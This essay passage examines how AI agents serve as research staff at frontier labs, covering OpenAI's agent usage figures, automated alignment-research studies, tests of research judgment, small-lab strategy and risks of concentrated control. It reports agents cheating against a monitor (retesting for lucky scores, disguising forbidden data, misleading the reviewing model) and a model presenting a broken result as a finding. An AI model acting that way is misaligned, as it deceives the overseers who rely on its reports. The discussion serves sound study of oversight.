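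Both studies are correlational. A famous group may get more chips and more citations because of its fame. Looking only at published papers could also understate the importance of chips, because a researcher who can't get enough of them may never finish the experiment and publish it. And a weak relationship among conference papers doesn't show what happens at a frontier lab when a researcher goes from 500 chips to 5,000.

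Export controls may offer a natural experiment, since foreign governments imposed them on Chinese labs. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports that AI benchmark scores rose after successive American restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Scores were also rising in countries without restrictions, so comparing scores before and after can't show that the restrictions helped. Scarcity may still have encouraged better methods, as it perhaps did at DeepSeek.

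A public computing centre could run a much better test. If it had more qualified applicants than it could supply with chips, it could choose among them by lottery and compare what the winners and losers produced over the next few years, including unpublished work. But few public centres could give each winner the thousands of chips that some researchers at frontier labs have.

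## AI agents as research staff

AI agents in frontier labs now write code, monitor training runs and analyse results, so counting people, as studies of scientific teams do, no longer measures a lab's labour well. The agents' work uses inference compute, so a lab can turn some of its chips into something like extra staff without hiring anyone.

Using agents as research staff changes what compute per researcher means. A lab with 40,000 chips for experiments and 60 people directing their use has 667 chips per person. If each person keeps 5.7 agents busy, which was OpenAI's figure in autumn 2026, the lab has about 400 workers, counting both people and agents, and 100 chips for each. The lab would still look extremely well equipped by the usual ratio, but it might have far more ideas than it could test.

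The agents themselves probably take up few chips compared with the experiments they help to start, which can need hundreds. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at customer prices. Anthropic's customers pay nearly $7 for every dollar of serving compute. If OpenAI's margin is similar, the median researcher's agents cost it about $340 a day, enough to rent seven chips around the clock at $2 an hour each.

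### What OpenAI measured

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. A November update put the figure at 5.7, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By then, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16.

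These figures count running time, so an agent that goes round in circles for eight hours adds as much as one that fixes a serious bug. Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's November update estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. The rates varied a lot with the kind of task:

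| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the trend doesn't measure the models alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter standard and calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% reliability only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Less reliable agents can still be very useful, but somebody has to find out which attempts failed.

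OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The first answer implies that a team of six with agents can do as much as a team of ten without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. This gain is large, but much smaller than 5.7 extra workers per person would suggest. The estimate is rough because nobody actually had to give anything up.

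Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, considered the polls very weak evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

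The two numbers don't necessarily conflict. If agents made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other 45%, the whole would go about twice as fast. People answering a quick poll may also have overestimated. Experiments also take time to run, however quickly somebody writes the code.

### One researcher and sixteen agents

Suppose a researcher gives agents tasks that would each take a person three hours. An agent spends two hours on each task and succeeds 46% of the time. The researcher needs ten minutes to define a task and 15 to check the result, so they can handle 19 tasks in an eight-hour day, which is about as many as five agents can attempt. Sixteen agents could attempt 64, but the researcher would have no time to define or check the other 45.

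| How the researcher works | Tasks a day | Successes | Human work replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, checks everything | 19 | 9 | 26 hours |
| 16 agents, checks everything | 19 | 9 | 26 hours |
| 16 agents, another model checks first | 27 | 11 | 33 hours |
| 16 agents, keeps three hours free to think | 12 | 6 | 17 hours |
| 16 agents, checks nothing | 48 | 22 | 66 hours, mixed with 26 failures |

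In the third row, the other model throws out 80% of the failures and, by mistake, 10% of the successes. This helps only a little because defining the tasks still takes time. More than half of the results in the last row are wrong, and the researcher doesn't know which, even though that row looks the most productive.

Assigning longer tasks doesn't solve the problem either. If each task would take a person six hours, and an agent succeeds 35% of the time and needs 40 minutes of the researcher's attention per task, the researcher can handle 12 tasks a day and gets about 25 hours of useful work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of 2026 needed at least one human intervention.

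Agents can direct other agents, and OpenAI's count of agents running at once includes those that other agents started. A researcher with 16 agents may therefore read only a few combined results. The agents directing the others act as a layer of management, with the usual drawback that the researcher learns only what they pass on.

The fourth row is closest to how a good researcher would want to work, since somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output. Staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra said the main ideas behind the models came mostly from people. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of the main ideas, while some pretraining specialists had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of these specialists believed people were still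 better at recognising promising ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

### Agents against 28 safety researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents on research where human judgment matters less because a computer can score the results. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to malicious instructions, and looked for training methods to reduce each one in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

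Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and code, so each could build on what the others tried. They never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure was completely hidden from them.

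The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, worked on the hidden benchmarks and helped models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

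The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test an idea and improve it after it failed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts score well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities.

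That check was fairly lenient. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Anyone considering such a method for a product would have to notice the drop and decide whether the trade was worthwhile.

The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than a researcher's pay for eight hours, though the agents also needed chips. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

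In a further experiment, closer to what a lab would need, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, whereas the Tülu 3 team had used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But the early version had already had some safety training, and the audit covers only the failures its designers thought to include.

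A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But the researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

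### Choosing between ideas

The same month, Anthropic published a test of research judgment in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed clearly, and a model has to identify which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

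The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the answers 77% of the time. If a lab used a knockout tournament to find the best of eight proposals, the best one would have to win three comparisons. A judge who is right 60% of the time would pick it in 22% of tournaments, compared with 46% for a judge who is right 77% of the time and 12.5% for random choice.

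With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's lead over guessing is uncertain. The test measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. But newer models don't seem to be closing the gap. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that scores fell over time once testers removed a shortcut in the questions, and that some models did worse than chance. One interpretation is that these models judge research by different criteria from the people who rated the proposals. If so, a lab that relied on them would get a different research programme from the one its staff wanted, though not necessarily a worse one.

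Agents have also struggled with whole projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a Princeton-led experiment that gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two attempts and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and finished with over half of their model budget unspent. When they found problems while reviewing their own work, they added caveats instead of changing course. These are failures of judgment rather than of coding, though two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew the agents' papers were AI-generated and may have preferred their own approach.

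Epoch AI's tests on its own work support the same conclusion. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why this still counts as failure. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

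In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for labs that want agents to review other agents.

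The standard is demanding, and Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because a model could do it well enough. Work that meets 82% of the requirements may save a person a lot of time, but the lab still needs that person, and the remaining 18% may be the part that needs an expert.

### Core Automation and the smaller lab

Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI after failing to get the compute and staff he wanted, has founded a lab called Core Automation on the idea that a small team with capable agents can do the work of a large one. The reasoning is that a conventional lab hires engineers to build its experiments and managers to coordinate the engineers. If agents build the experiments, the lab mainly needs people with good ideas, and a few such people can coordinate without managers. The money saved on salaries can go towards compute. The lab can also organise itself around agents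 from the start, whereas Meta tried to impose small teams and agents on an existing workforce.

Lemire (2026) makes a similar argument about universities in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*. A professor with a research plan used to spend most of a grant on graduate students to carry it out. Now the professor can give the plan to an AI as a prompt. Lemire expects more discoveries by researchers working alone, and thinks access to the best models will matter far more than access to many well-paid students.

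Agents probably let a small lab do more than it used to, but this doesn't show that it will overtake a large lab, because large labs have agents too. If agents make everyone 1.7 times as productive, a lab of 50 does the work of 85 people and a lab of 1,000 does the work of 1,700. The small lab catches up only if it uses agents much better, or if the large lab wastes most of its extra labour on coordination and on experiments it lacks the chips to run.

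Large labs can also use their own agents more cheaply and get new models sooner. A lab of 50 people who used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would spend about $30 million a year at list prices, while OpenAI pays only what it costs to run them. Anthropic made its fastest progress with internal models it had not released, so a lab that buys its agents may be using older models. Its supplier may also be a competitor that could withdraw access. OpenAI planned to stop SpaceX's Grok Build from using OpenAI models, but changed its mind.

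Core Automation could avoid some of this by training its own agents, but it would need much more compute. Its approach makes the most sense for a neglected problem such as continual learning, where a small group with an unusual idea doesn't have to outspend OpenAI on work OpenAI is already doing.

### What agents do for safety work

Safety research has often lacked people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a forerunner of the August study, that human researchers were the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Agents at $4 an hour could relieve that shortage and do tedious work that a busy small team tends to skip, such as rerunning every safety test whenever somebody changes the model.

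OpenAI's Superalignment team had the opposite problem, with researchers but too few chips. Agents wouldn't have solved it, and could have made it worse by proposing more experiments. The August study avoided the problem because each experiment took half an hour on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model has been working for days, so testing each remedy would take much longer. They worry that progress on safety could then fall behind capabilities, where results come back faster. Agents also have nothing to optimise when a danger is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

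So far, agents have not reduced the demand for human safety researchers at OpenAI. Between January and September, the documented time its staff spent on safety and alignment grew by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth came from new hires and transfers, and it picked up after agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A lab under less pressure might hire fewer safety staff because agents are cheap.

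That would leave fewer people who understand what the lab is doing. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding them. This saved everybody time. But an engineer answering questions at office hours can also find out that another team is training something alarming, and an agent that answers the same questions may have no reason to tell anyone else about the training.

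Checking the work also gets harder. Each of the 1,601 methods in the August study came with a readable paper, so a person could work out what an agent had tried, but reading all the papers at 15 minutes each would take one person about ten weeks. Anthropic used models to check the code and look for cheating, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is a bad score for a small model. If agents are changing the training of a frontier model, somebody should probably read at least the changes that go into it, and the number of people able to do so limits how fast the lab can safely go.

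### Control by very few people

Fewer staff would also mean less resistance to the people in charge. The leaders of a large company need thousands of people to cooperate, and those people can refuse, resign or tell outsiders what is going on. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring back Sam Altman by threatening to resign, which worked because the company would have been worth little without them. If agents could do most of the research, a walkout would matter much less, and so would the objections of safety researchers.

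The argument is that control over advanced AI could then pass to the few people who decide what the agents work on and what instructions they follow. There has already been a small-scale example of control through instructions at xAI, where one unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 altered its behaviour for users everywhere. A similar change at a lab would redirect all its research agents at once, and none of them would check with a colleague whether the new instructions seemed right. If those agents were also better than people at hacking or persuasion, the people directing them would have power well beyond the company.

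This is probably not close. Agents fail more than half of their three-hour tasks, so they can't replace a workforce. A lab also depends on chip makers, electricity, investors and governments, any of which could object. Several labs have models of roughly similar ability, so none can easily dictate to the others. Developers could also train agents to refuse illegal orders and could record everything the agents do, which would make some wrongdoing harder to hide than it is among people.

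These protections could weaken. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a lab's agents sped up its research more than its rivals' agents did, and it kept its best models to itself, it could pull ahead without outsiders noticing. The people who train agents to refuse certain orders can also train them to follow those orders. A lab could reduce this risk by requiring several people from different parts of the company to approve any change to the agents' instructions, as long as no single leader can override or replace them all.

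Outside assessors can take over some of the questioning that a large staff used to do. METR saw internal benchmark scores and compute figures at Anthropic and conducted about 15 interviews, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had a serious reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on a small group at METR to question a few people at Anthropic.

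OpenAI wants the law to require labs to report how much AI is speeding up their research, and says highly capable AI must be democratically governed. It wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It didn't say how many people take part in those decisions.
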